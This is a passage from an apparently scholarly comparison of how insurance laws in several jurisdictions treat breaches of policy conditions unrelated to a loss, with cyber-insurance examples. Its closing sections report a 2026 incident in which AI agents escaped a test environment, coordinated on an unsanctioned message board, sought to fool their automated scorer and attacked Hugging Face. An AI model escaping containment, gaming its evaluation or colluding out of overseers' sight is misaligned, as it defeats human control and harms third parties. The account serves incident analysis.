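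The New Zealand list resembles Blackwood's idea of a term that defines the risk as a whole. Both include limits on place and use, but the list also covers the driver. O'Bryant's missing licence would probably come within the exemption for qualifications, so in New Zealand his family could have lost the claim that the Nebraska court revived. A list makes such results easier to foresee, but it also fixes them in advance, including for a driver who has lost his licence over a debt.

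### Drafting around the rule

The way an insurer words a requirement can therefore affect how much protection a policyholder gets. Suppose an insurer wants a warehouse to have a certified burglar alarm. The certificate lapses after cover begins, and an electrical fault then starts a fire that destroys the owner's stock. No court has ruled on the wordings in the following table, so the results are predictions based on the decisions discussed here.

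| Wording of the requirement | England | Texas | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner warrants that the alarm has a current certificate. | Section 11 applies, and the insurer pays. | The lapse is a breach that did not contribute to the fire, so the insurer pays. | The insurer pays. |
| Cover is suspended while the certificate is out of date. | Section 11 still applies, and the insurer pays. | The owner has promised nothing, so the insurer can probably refuse unless a court follows *Puckett*. | The wording is still a condition, so the insurer pays. |
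| The owner warrants that all protective equipment, including alarms and sprinklers, has current certificates. | The insurer can refuse if courts follow *MOK*, because sprinklers reduce the risk of fire. | The lapse still did not contribute, so the insurer pays. | The insurer pays. |
| The policy insures "a warehouse with a certified burglar alarm". | The insurer can refuse on a broad reading of the exception, but must pay on the Singapore judge's reading. | The wording defines the scope of cover, so the insurer can probably refuse. | The insurer probably pays, because the court looks at function. |

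The best wording for an insurer differs between England and Texas. In England, an insurer can benefit from bundling several requirements into one term, because section 11 is read as applying to the term as a whole. Bundling does not help under a statute that requires the breach itself to have contributed to the loss. An insurer can avoid the Texas statute by writing the requirement as an exclusion instead of a promise, but this makes little difference in England, where section 11 also covers exclusions. A British insurer of businesses can also contract out of section 11 altogether if it makes the change clear enough.

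Nebraska's rule is the hardest for insurers to avoid by rewording a term, because the state's court judges a term by its effect rather than its wording. An insurer there could still exclude theft from a warehouse without a working alarm, since that exclusion applies only to the kind of loss an alarm is meant to prevent.

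## How close the link between breach and loss must be

Even when a statute clearly covers the breached term, a court must still decide how closely the breach has to be connected with the loss. An expired fire extinguisher tag has nothing to do with a grounding on almost any view of causation, but most disputes are less clear. For example, a yacht sinks in a hurricane without the captain its policy required, or a helicopter crashes with a pilot who has logged about two-thirds of the required flying hours. Nobody can know for certain whether these losses would have happened if the policyholder had complied. The result then depends on whether the breach must have actually contributed to the loss or need only have made it more likely.

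Under a *contribution test*, the policyholder loses cover only if the breach helped to cause the actual loss. Under an *increased-risk test*, the policyholder loses cover if the breach raised, or could have raised, the risk of the loss, even if it did not cause the loss. Contribution tests are generally harder on insurers, because a breach can easily raise the risk of a loss without causing it.

### Sprinklers, a horse and a tractor

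Nebraska and Texas both use contribution tests. Under section 44-358 of the Nebraska Revised Statutes, *Policies; misrepresentations; warranties; conditions; effect* (2023), a breach must exist at the time of the loss and "contribute to the loss" before an insurer can rely on it. If an owner in Nebraska lets the sprinklers fail in March and repairs them in April, the insurer therefore cannot rely on that failure to deny a claim for a fire in May. Section 862.054 of the Texas Insurance Code, *Fire Insurance* (2001), has a narrower scope but similarly provides that a breach is no defence unless it "contributed to cause the destruction of the property."

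Neither statute defines contribution, though easy cases don't need a definition. In 1938 a federal appeals court thought a jury could decide whether a Nebraska storage company had neglected its sprinklers and whether the neglect had contributed to its loss. Cases are harder when the breach affects the property's location. The case notes to section 44-358 include a 1933 decision about an insured horse that was moved to a place the policy did not cover, where lightning killed it. The court held that the move had contributed to the loss. The lightning would presumably have missed the horse at home, but whoever moved it could not have known that, and the new place may have been no more exposed to lightning than the old one.

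New Zealand's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in *New Zealand Insurance Co Ltd v Harris* (1990), which Song discusses in *Causation or correlation* (2023). A policy on a tractor excluded any loss while the tractor was out on hire, and a fire destroyed it during a hire. The country's 1977 statute let the owner recover if the hire had not caused or contributed to the loss. The tractor would presumably have escaped the fire if the owner had kept it at home, so in one sense the hire was a cause. The court rejected this reasoning because a "simplistic 'but for' approach" would deprive the statute of much of its effect. It said that the insurer had no good reason to refuse payment if the hire had not in itself increased the risk of the loss.

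This seems a better way to understand contribution than the horse case. It also means that a contribution test still involves risk, because the court has to ask whether the breach made this sort of loss more likely, and then whether the loss happened in that way.

### A hurricane and a missing captain

Florida's statute for marine and transport insurance refers to risk, but Florida courts apply it almost as if it required the breach to have contributed to the loss. Under section 627.409(2) of the Florida Statutes, *Representations in applications; warranties* (2025), a breach is no defence unless it "increased the hazard by any means within the control of the insured." Read alone, this wording seems to let an insurer rely on a breach that increased some hazard, even if that hazard never materialised.

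Upchurch (1981), in *Pickett v. Woods*, read the statute more narrowly. A light aircraft had crashed while its airworthiness certificate was invalid, and the policy excluded flights without a valid one. The pilot, who was not qualified to fly on instruments, had flown into bad weather and hit the ground while trying to land. Upchurch thought the statute was meant to stop insurers from relying on an omission "playing no part in the loss," even though an uncertified plane is presumably more hazardous, on average, than a certified one. He sent the case back for a finding on whether the invalid certificate had increased the hazard. He added that the insurer's reading would let it gain from the lapse by keeping the premium while owing nothing.

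The same statute decided the case of the *My Lady*, a yacht that sank at its dock during Hurricane Irma in 2017. The policy required a full-time captain and crew, and the owner, Ocean Reef Charters, had neither. The owner presented evidence that the yacht sank because a dock piling unexpectedly failed, according to the 2021 appeal decision, *Travelers Prop. Cas. Co. of Am. v. Ocean Reef Charters LLC*. The trial judge ruled for the insurer, Travelers, reasoning that federal maritime law required strict compliance with warranties. The appeals court held that Florida law governed the captain and crew warranties. It kept the strict federal rule for limits on where a vessel may sail but found no such rule for marine warranties in general, according to the law firm Mills Black's *The 11th Circuit applies the universal legal principle of "it depends"*.

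Travelers then had to connect the missing captain with what happened to this yacht. Insurance Journal reports that the appeals court ruled for the owner in 2023, looking to "the circumstances of the specific accident." Justia's *Travelers Property Casualty Company of America v. Ocean Reef Charters LLC* (2023), a summary of that ruling, explains that Travelers had no expert who could say what a professional captain would have done, so a jury would have had to guess.

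The same court had decided a similar case a few months earlier. Hurricane Dorian destroyed the *Serendipity*, a 61-foot yacht, in the Bahamas in 2019. According to Judge Marcus's opinion, the insurers argued that the owner had broken a warranty to employ a full-time captain and so increased the hazard. They said the yacht should have gone to Florida as the storm approached. But Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Dorian at first seemed to be heading for central Florida before it turned towards Great Abaco, where the yacht was. A prudent captain might therefore have kept it there. The court held that the effect of the breach was a disputed question of fact and reversed the judgment the insurers had won without a trial.

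### Wisconsin and New York

Under section 631.11(3) of the Wisconsin Statutes, a breach counts if it exists at the time of the loss and either contributes to the loss or "increases the risk at the time of the loss." An insurer that cannot prove that a breach contributed to the loss can therefore still rely on it by proving that it increased the risk.

However, the statute does not specify which risk. If it means the risk of the loss that happened, an insurer cannot rely on expired extinguisher tags to deny cover for a grounding. If it means the risk of any insured loss, the insurer can, because unreliable extinguishers put a yacht in greater danger from fire at all times, including when it runs aground. The first reading is more sensible, since the second would restore much of strict forfeiture, but the wording permits either.

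New York's legislature was more explicit about this. The New York State Senate's text of section 3106, *Warranty defined; effect of breach* (2014), lets an insurer rely on a breach that "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury within the coverage." This includes the risk of any loss the policy covers, not only the one that happened. If the policy specifies distinct kinds of loss, however, the breach defeats claims only for the kind to which the warranty relates. For example, a warranty about a burglar alarm cannot defeat a fire claim under a policy that lists fire and theft separately. The section does not similarly limit the time or place of the loss.

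A New York appeals court applied this test to a shipment of women's clothing worth about $150,000. In March 2000, armed robbers allegedly stole the goods from a truck that had been parked on a Mexico City street for about five hours, waiting to enter the airport's customs area. The owner had warranted that one escort vehicle would travel in front of the truck and another behind it, each with two armed guards, a two-way radio and mobile phones. The men with the truck had left the radios in a nearby building. One of the men, who had been asleep, later wrote that they were truckers, not guards.

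Sullivan (2003), in *Star City Sportswear v Yasuda Fire & Mar. Ins. Co. of Am*, ruled for the insurer. The owner had not argued that the breach was immaterial, and Sullivan thought its materiality beyond dispute even so, because proper escorts "might well have persuaded the hijackers to look elsewhere." He did not ask whether these particular hijackers would have been put off, which would have been the main question under a contribution test. Two of the five judges dissented. They accepted his test but disagreed that the evidence of a breach was clear enough to avoid a trial.

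Section 3106 does not protect policyholders from the strict rule for warranties about the perils of travel on seas or inland waters, so it did not help Raiders. The policy's name does not determine whether this exemption applies. Star City had a "Marine Open Cargo" policy, but Sullivan treated the theft from a parked truck as a non-marine case. By contrast, in *Red Top Brewing Co. v. Mazzotti et al* (1953), the 2nd Circuit applied an earlier version of the exemption to a cargo warranty because the main risk was that insects would infest the goods during the sea voyage.

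### What section 11(3) requires

Section 11(3) of the UK Act protects a policyholder whose breach "could not have increased the risk" of the actual loss, given when, where and how it happened. This test is better for insurers than New York's in one respect and worse in another.

English law is better for insurers than New York law in one respect, because a possible increase in risk is enough, and the increase need not be material. Suppose a warehouse's sprinkler inspection is a week overdue when fire breaks out. A New York court might decide that the delay did not materially increase the risk. An English policyholder would have to show that the inspection could not have found a relevant fault. English law is worse for insurers in another respect, because the court must look at the circumstances of the actual loss. If a warehouse lacks the night guard its policy requires, the insurer cannot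 use that breach to deny a claim for a theft at noon.

The government's notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* state that, under section 11, a "direct causal link between the breach and the ultimate loss is not required." An insurer should not reject a flood claim because the homeowner fitted the wrong type of window lock, but if a burglar enters the house, the insurer does not have to prove that the right lock would have kept him out.

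According to Song, the English and Scottish Law Commissions proposed a rule requiring actual causation in 2007 but later dropped it because it did not suit every warranty. For example, a business's past insurance claims help an insurer to predict future ones without causing them. An insurer would also want to know about an employee's criminal record, even though the record does not cause a later theft. If cover depended on causation, insurers could not enforce warranties about facts like these.

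This is a good reason for treating some warranties differently, but it has less force for safety conditions. An insurer asks about past claims to learn what sort of customer it has, whereas it asks for a sprinkler mainly because sprinklers put out fires. A causation rule for sprinklers would be consistent with a different rule for claims histories.

The Commissions had a second reason, which also applies to safety conditions. They wanted a court to consider only "whether compliance might usually be thought to reduce the chances" of that type of loss. Neither side would then have to prove what caused the loss, or what would have happened if the policyholder had complied.

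### Headlights and black ice

Song argues that section 11(3) mixes causation with correlation. The words "could have increased the risk" suggest judging, from the time the insurer took on the risk, whether breaches of this sort generally go with more losses of this sort. An actuary could answer that from claims records, without knowing anything about the loss in dispute. But "in the circumstances in which it occurred" suggests looking back from the loss to see whether this breach had anything to do with it.

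Two examples from the Law Commissions show this mixture. In both, a policyholder warrants that a vehicle will be roadworthy, but its left headlight is defective. If the vehicle skids on black ice in the dark, the insurer does not have to pay, because the headlight could have contributed. If it collides with a truck in broad daylight, the insurer must pay. The general danger of driving with a defective headlight is the same in both cases, and only the accidents differ. Two insurance-law scholars, Merkin and Gürses, concluded from the reference to circumstances that section 11(3) does require a court to consider causation. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, had warned while the bill was before Parliament that it would introduce causation indirectly.

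A test of pure correlation would have a worse problem. It would protect hardly anybody, because almost any breach is some evidence of carelessness. Song imagines claims records which show that buildings without burglar alarms have more fires, because cautious owners tend to install alarms of every kind. The lack of a burglar alarm would then count as something that could have increased the risk of fire, and the insurer could refuse to pay for a fire. The same reasoning would have defeated Raiders' claim for the grounding, since an owner who ignores extinguisher tags for four years may well be careless about charts and depth sounders too.

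Song's solution is to require what philosophers call general causation. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim, and it can be true even if nobody can show that smoking caused a particular person's cancer. Similarly, on her reading, the insurer never has to show that the breach caused the loss, but a breach counts only if breaches of that sort tend to cause losses of that sort. This excludes the coincidental link between burglar alarms and fires. The court then uses the actual circumstances to exclude breaches that had no bearing on the loss, such as the defective headlight in daylight.

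This seems to be the best reading of an awkward provision, but it does not settle how much detail the "circumstances" include. Song raises the case of a contractor who comes to install a missing burglar alarm and negligently starts a fire. The contractor would not have been there if the owner had installed the alarm on time. Song leaves open whether the insurer must pay. The New Zealand court's reasoning about the tractor suggests that it should, because going without a burglar alarm is not the sort of breach that causes fires.

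The Law Commissions' second reason is also the best reply to Song. A test that is untidy in theory may still be worth having if it avoids trials about what would have happened without the breach. Such trials can be awkward, as the Florida yacht cases show. In *Serendipity*, the parties had to argue about what an imaginary captain would have done as the forecasts changed. An English court would ask whether the lack of a captain could have increased the risk of losing a yacht in a hurricane. It plainly could have, so the insurer would probably win without much argument. This is quicker and more predictable, but only because section 11 resolves doubtful cases in the insurer's favour.

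The English test also involves some hypotheticals. The daylight example depends on the fact that the driver would not have needed the headlights even if they had worked, though nobody needs an expert to establish that. The most workable line is probably between plain facts about the loss, such as the time of day, and arguments about how well the missing precaution would have performed. Under that approach, the driver who skidded could not argue that a working headlight would not have shown him the ice. But neither the Act nor the notes draw this line, and a court that agreed with Merkin and Gürses might let him make the argument.

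### Australia and Germany

Under all the rules described so far, a breach either defeats the claim or has no effect on it. Section 54 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984 allows results in between, but it does not apply to marine insurance.

The section divides policyholders' acts and omissions after taking out the policy into two groups. The first contains those that a court could reasonably regard as "capable of causing or contributing to a loss" that the policy covers, including breaches of most safety conditions. The insurer may refuse the claim unless the policyholder proves that the breach caused no part of the loss. If the breach caused only part of the loss, the insurer must pay for the rest. Suppose a fire starts in one storeroom and spreads to a second because the owner has removed the fire door between them. The insurer can refuse to pay for the second storeroom but not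 for the first.

For any other act or omission, the insurer must pay the claim minus an amount that "fairly represents" the harm to its interests. If a shopkeeper reports a $100,000 theft so late that the insurer loses the chance to recover $20,000 of the goods, the insurer might pay $80,000. It can be hard to measure how much a breach cost the insurer, but this approach prevents the insurer from refusing the whole claim over a small harm.

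Under Germany's Insurance Contract Act (Versicherungsvertragsgesetz, or VVG), cover depends on both fault and causation. Section 28(2) allows a policy to release the insurer from paying if the policyholder deliberately breaches a duty under the policy. If the breach was grossly negligent, the insurer can reduce the payment according to how serious the fault was. Even after a deliberate breach, however, section 28(3) requires the insurer to pay to the extent that the breach affected neither the loss nor the insurer's ability to establish what had happened and what it owed.

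The German protection does not extend to fraud. A factory owner who knowingly skips a sprinkler inspection can still recover for a flood. If he also forges the inspection certificate to deceive the insurer, he can lose the flood claim, even though neither the missed inspection nor the forgery contributed to the flood. The exception makes sense because an insurer can adjust its prices for some carelessness, but it cannot price a risk if it cannot trust the records. Section 11 of the UK Act has no equivalent exception.

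### Pilots, certificates and the majority view

Where no statute applied, American courts had to decide whether a breach unrelated to the loss defeated a claim. Many of the leading cases concern light aircraft, because aviation policies commonly require a valid airworthiness certificate and a pilot with specified experience.

Spears (1984) surveyed the split in *Puckett v. US Fire Ins. Co*, the Texas case about the missed inspection (*Pickett* is the Florida one). He listed decisions under the law of twelve states that had allowed insurers to refuse claims without showing causation. One was a 1973 decision from Nebraska, made despite the state's statute, on a policy that excluded flights by pilots without a medical certificate. Decisions from six other states had required causation. Spears conceded that this second group was smaller but thought it had the better rule. He held that the insurer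 could avoid liability only if the failure to inspect had caused the crash, alone or with other causes.

The wording of the insurance policy was clear, so Spears could not reach this result by interpreting it. He relied instead on public policy, and treated the Texas anti-technicality statute as evidence of it, although the statute did not cover aviation liability. He also borrowed Upchurch's point that insurers would otherwise gain from lapsed certificates. And he argued that federal rules imposed hundreds of maintenance requirements, some trivial, so an owner could hardly know whether a certificate was valid.

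The last argument was weak on the facts. Chief Justice Pope pointed out in dissent that the owners knew they had missed the annual inspection. They were thinking of selling the plane and had not decided whether to pay for the inspection first. Pope questioned whether aircraft safety was a technicality. He also objected that the court was adding a term to a clear contract, and that insurers had no means of inspecting aircraft themselves.

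A Texas court answered that question in a later case. In October 2001 a helicopter belonging to Holt Helicopters crashed while herding cattle in New Mexico. The policy required any pilot not named in it to have logged at least 1,000 hours in helicopters, and this pilot had logged 685. AIG, which handled the insurance, argued that *Puckett* did not apply, because a pilot's experience was more than a technicality, since it affected the premium and was part of the basis on which the insurer had agreed to provide cover.

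Simmons (2006), in *AIG Aviation, Inc. v. Holt Helicopters, Inc*, replied that the same was true of an airworthiness certificate. In her view, a breach is a "technicality" if it had nothing to do with the loss, even if the term breached is vital to safety in general. Duncan (2006), dissenting in the same case, thought the experience requirement was different in kind. Simmons's argument is stronger, because the Texas statute that inspired *Puckett* does not distinguish between important and unimportant terms.

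The Holt case also shows that the choice of test could change the result. One of AIG's vice presidents believed that the pilot's inexperience had probably contributed to the loss. He wrote in an internal email that a device linking the helicopter's engine to its controls worked poorly above 5,000 feet, and that the pilot had never flown that high before. The jury was not persuaded, so Holt recovered. Under section 11(3), the possibility that inexperience contributed would probably have been enough for AIG to avoid paying, because Holt would have had to show that more experience could not have reduced the risk.

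The dispute was also expensive. The jury's verdict led to an award of $65,000 for the helicopter and $282,910 for the trial lawyers, plus $130,000 because AIG had knowingly refused the claim without a reasonable investigation. Not all of this was the cost of arguing about causation, but the amounts give some support to the Law Commissions' wish to avoid such trials.

Willett (2008) dissented when the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear *AIG Aviation (Texas), Inc. v. Holt Helicopters, Inc*. He complained that Texas courts enforced home, health and general liability policies as written but rewrote aviation policies. He cited a 1986 survey which found that most courts did not require causation when a policyholder broke a term about pilots, and he argued that public safety called for strict enforcement in aviation above all. His point about consistency is a good one, since it is odd for judges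 to extend a fire insurance statute to aircraft but not to other policies. But it does not show that strict forfeiture is the better rule, because the Texas courts could also have become consistent by requiring causation more widely.

### Three losses compared

The following table applies each test to three losses. In the first, a yacht with uninspected fire equipment runs aground. In the second, a warehouse lacks the night guard its policy requires, and thieves strike at midday. In the third, burglars rob a shop with a broken alarm, but they had the skill to defeat a working one without setting it off. The table assumes that each test applies to the policy, which for the yacht means ignoring the marine exemptions in New York and Australia. It also assumes that the facts are undisputed and that the policyholder was careless but honest. The results are predictions from the wording and the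 cases. The tests run roughly from hardest on insurers to easiest.

| Test | Uninspected fire equipment, grounding | No night guard, midday theft | Broken alarm, expert burglars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (Nebraska, Texas, *Puckett*) | Insurer pays | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |
| Australia, section 54 | Insurer pays | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |
| Germany, section 28(3) | Insurer pays | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |
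| Florida, "increased the hazard" | Insurer pays | Insurer pays | Insurer probably pays |
| Wisconsin, either link | Insurer probably pays | Insurer pays | Insurer can refuse |
| England, section 11(3) | Insurer pays | Insurer pays | Insurer can probably refuse |
| New York, "materially increases the risk" | Insurer pays if the policy lists fire and grounding separately | Insurer can probably refuse | Insurer can refuse |
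| Strict forfeiture (the majority view without a statute) | Insurer can refuse | Insurer can refuse | Insurer can refuse |

The grounding claim has nearly the same result everywhere except under strict forfeiture. Wisconsin is uncertain because its statute doesn't specify which "risk" it means. In New York, the result depends on how the insurer has described the cover. If the policy lists fire and grounding as distinct kinds of loss, the breach affects only fire claims. If it insures the yacht against all physical damage, the insurer can argue that unreliable extinguishers materially increase the risk of damage within the cover, and that this is enough to deny the grounding claim. A court might resist such a harsh result, but the argument follows from the first sentence of the test.

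New York and English law treat the midday theft differently. A missing night guard materially increases the risk of theft, and theft is the kind of loss to which the warranty relates, so the New York insurer can probably refuse to pay. The English policyholder can point out that the guard would have been off duty at midday. The Wisconsin insurer must pay because the relevant risk under the state's statute is the risk at the time of the loss, and the breach made no difference to the risk at midday.

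The burglary is the hardest case. A contribution test favours the shopkeeper, since a working alarm would have changed nothing. The Australian and German rules lead to the same result because they also depend on what the breach caused. Florida's wording could support the insurer, but its courts have required the breach to play some part in the loss, so the shopkeeper should recover there too.

In New York and Wisconsin, the insurer can rely on the ordinary effect of a broken alarm, which is to make burglary more likely. Sullivan's reasoning about the hijackers also supports the insurer. An English court would probably let the insurer refuse the claim too, because the Law Commissions did not want courts to consider what would have happened if the alarm had worked. The shopkeeper's best argument is that the burglars' skill was one of the circumstances in which the loss occurred. If a court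 accepted that, the English test would be very close to a contribution test.

The insurer has some case here, even though the breach made no difference. The shopkeeper promised a working alarm and may have paid less for cover because of that promise. Most burglars are not experts, and a shopkeeper with a broken alarm has a strong incentive to claim that his were. He will rarely have good evidence of this unless the police catch the burglars or the burglars leave their equipment behind.

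## Who must prove the link, and with what evidence

A judge has to decide the claim even if nobody can show whether the burglars who robbed the shop with the broken alarm were experts. The party that has to prove the point carries the *burden of proof*, and loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced.

The burden of proof mattered in the case of the *My Lady*, where Travelers lost because it lacked expert evidence about the missing captain. If the owner had carried the burden, that lack of evidence would have counted against the owner instead.

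### Who carries the burden

Section 11(3) of the UK Act puts the burden on the policyholder, who keeps the cover only "if it shows" that the breach could not have increased the risk. The insurer has to prove the breach, but it does not have to explain how the breach increased the risk.

The Texas fire insurance statute does not mention the burden of proof. Simmons dealt with the question in the helicopter crash case. The state's insurance code at the time required insurers to prove any "avoidance or affirmative defense", including exclusions. AIG argued that its requirement for an experienced pilot was instead a condition precedent, so the flight was never covered. Simmons found no Texas authority that helped AIG. She pointed to a 1988 case in which the pilot had 200 hours of experience and the policy required 2,000, and the insurer still had to prove that the breach had contributed to the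 crash. Her ruling applied the *Puckett* rule for aircraft, so it does not strictly settle the burden under the fire statute. But that rule came from the fire statute, so it would be odd if the burden were different.

Nebraska's statute also doesn't specify who must prove the link, but its courts, too, place the burden on the insurer. In *Devese*, the case of the truck driver with the suspended licence, the insurer had to prove the connection. The case notes to Nebraska Statutes' *§ 44-358 — Policies; misrepresentations; warranties; conditions; effect* include a similar decision from 1931. A policyholder who had broken conditions about other insurance and a foreclosure could still recover because there was no evidence that either breach had contributed to the loss.

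Under section 54 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act, the policyholder must prove that the breach did not cause the loss for most breaches of safety conditions, because these breaches are usually capable of contributing to a covered loss.

In Germany, the insurer must prove a deliberate breach to refuse the whole claim, while a policyholder who denies gross negligence must disprove it. Section 28(3) does not expressly say who must prove that the breach made no difference. German lawyers treat this as an exception that the policyholder must prove, and call this proof the *Kausalitätsgegenbeweis*, or counter-proof of causation.

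Suppose a warehouse owner deliberately skips a sprinkler inspection that the policy requires, and a fire then ruins both the building and the sprinkler valves. One expert thinks the valves opened but the fire was too fierce for the sprinklers. Another thinks the valves had seized and an inspector would have noticed. The following table shows what happens at three levels of belief that the missed inspection contributed to the loss. Judges rarely put numbers on their beliefs, but common-law courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not. German judges have to be convinced of it, which is a higher standard.

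| Who must prove what | 30% likely | Evenly balanced | 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Nebraska: the insurer, that the breach contributed | Insurer pays | Insurer pays | Insurer can refuse |
| Australia: the owner, that the breach caused no part of the loss | Insurer pays | Insurer can refuse | Insurer can refuse |
| Germany: the owner, that the breach made no difference | Insurer can probably refuse | Insurer can refuse | Insurer can refuse |
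| England: the owner, that the breach could not have increased the risk | Insurer can refuse | Insurer can refuse | Insurer can refuse |

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the result. Nebraska and Australia both apply a test of what the breach caused, but they reach opposite results on the same evidence because they place the burden on different parties. The experts disagree about whether there was a fault, but the English owner loses in every column because skipping an inspection *could* have left one in place, even if there probably was none.

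The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on policyholders is that they know their own premises and keep the maintenance records, which seems fair for a warehouse. But the insurer chose the condition and took the premium, and it can hire investigators more easily than a small business can.

### Two disputed cyber claims

Cyber insurance is the private practice most similar to insurance for AI developers. Computer intrusions leave logs, which the policyholder usually owns, and insurers commonly require a list of security measures.

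In February 2024 attackers disabled about 80% of the computer network of Hamilton, Ontario, and demanded roughly C$18.5 million. The city did not pay. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on recovery, and its insurer had refused its claim. According to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025), city staff said the insurer refused because Hamilton had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires anyone logging in to give a second proof of identity.

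*Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (Global News, 2025) reports that the policy excluded losses for which the missing authentication was the root cause of the breach. The insurer had therefore apparently written a causal-link rule into its policy, rather than strict forfeiture. The rule looks generous to the policyholder, since a gap that merely contributed to an attack might not count as the root cause. However, the article gives a journalist's paraphrase of the clause, and the exact wording matters a good deal.

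In Canada, as elsewhere, an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Hamilton's insurer never had to do so in court because the city did not sue. The city obtained an outside review, which found that the refusal was consistent with the policy. Hamilton Independent's *Hamilton cyberattack insurance claim denied due to policy exclusion* reports that the city had completed a third-party forensic analysis before it filed its claim. If the finding about the root cause came from that analysis, the insurer denied the claim using evidence the city had paid for.

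A court might have found causation harder to decide than the reviewer did. The attackers got in through an internet-facing server, studied the city's systems covertly, and then encrypted them. One councillor complained that many departments had no security protocols and that councillors had received virtually no training. Better monitoring might have caught the attackers while they were still studying the systems, even without the extra login step. Another councillor said the insurer had asked for that step in late 2022 and that the city knew in 2023 that it was not complying. This makes the non-compliance look worse but doesn't show what caused the loss.

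The local television station CHCH put Hamilton's refused claim at $5 million, less than the headlines suggest. On that figure, the city would have had to find more than $13 million even if the insurer had paid.

Columbia Casualty, a subsidiary of the American insurer CNA, used much looser wording in its policy for Cottage Health, which runs hospitals in southern California. For about two months in 2013, anyone on the internet could access the records of some 32,500 patients. Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) gives the insurer's side of the dispute. Cottage had answered "yes" in its application for cover when asked, among other things, whether it checked for security patches every week, replaced factory settings and audited its vendors once a year.

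Two policy terms turned those answers into continuing duties. An exclusion removed cover for any loss "in any way involving" a failure to maintain the listed controls. A condition precedent required Cottage to maintain all of them and did not mention any link to the loss. Read literally, the condition would let the insurer refuse a claim over a stolen laptop because Cottage had missed a vendor audit.

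Columbia alleged causation anyway. It said that patients' records became available through Google because Cottage had left factory settings in place that allowed anonymous access to its server. If true, that is a direct link. Columbia also blamed failures to install patches, reassess risks, detect intruders and track changes to the network. These are harder to connect with the loss, because a patch does not help much if the server allows anonymous access. Columbia would have had to separate the factory settings from the other failures under a contribution test, but it had little reason to do so under the wording "in any way involving".

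The complaint also said that Cottage failed or refused to supply evidence of its checks on a vendor that allegedly contributed to the exposure. Missing paperwork like this is some evidence that Cottage never made the checks, but much weaker evidence that they would have prevented the loss.

The 2015 ruling was about procedure, although the dispute is often cited as a test of such clauses. Columbia sued in May 2015, and a federal court dismissed the case in July because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first. Business Insurance (2015) noted that the court had not addressed whether the exclusion was acceptable. Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May.

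By then Columbia had funded a $4.125 million settlement with the patients and spent more than $1 million on legal and other costs, while reserving the right to reclaim all of it from Cottage. Columbia therefore funded the settlement before anyone decided whether Cottage was covered.

### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of the evidence an AI catastrophe might leave. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had been operating under reduced safeguards.

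OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No insurance claim was in dispute, so the conditions for investigating causation were probably fairly favourable.

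The investigators established a good deal about what the agents did and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and thought Hugging Face's systems might hold clues.

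OpenAI's technical report describes the earlier events. Agents had started leaving each other messages in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The company took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

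If OpenAI had promised an insurer that it would stop any evaluation in which agents escaped their limits, it would arguably have broken that promise on June 27. It is much less clear that the breach would have contributed to the attack in July. Stopping the run might have led somebody to take the message board seriously, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp its significance at the time. But the agents later escaped through a different flaw. The research model had also been trained while agents could already use an unintended message board, so it may have picked up the habit before June 27. A court would have to guess what OpenAI's staff would have done over the following two weeks.

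The switched-off safeguards are easier to assess. OpenAI had disabled the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The external investigation did not cover whether the filters would have prevented the attack, but Wijk and colleagues thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI said that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If an insurance policy required these safeguards during tests, a breach of that requirement would therefore have a fairly clear link to the attack, but a developer could hardly accept the requirement and still run this kind of test.

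The hardest question is how the models came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. The August investigation did not cover training, so if a developer had breached a safety condition on training, an insurer could not have used the outside report to link that breach to the attack.

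### Logs, combined failures and reruns

OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about its own agents. Wijk and colleagues worked at its offices for six days over three visits. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators said the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise.

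The choice of records affected what the reviewers found. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, and the reviewers revised their report significantly. Although OpenAI cooperated, its first selection gave an incomplete picture. A developer with billions of dollars of cover at stake would have less reason to cooperate.

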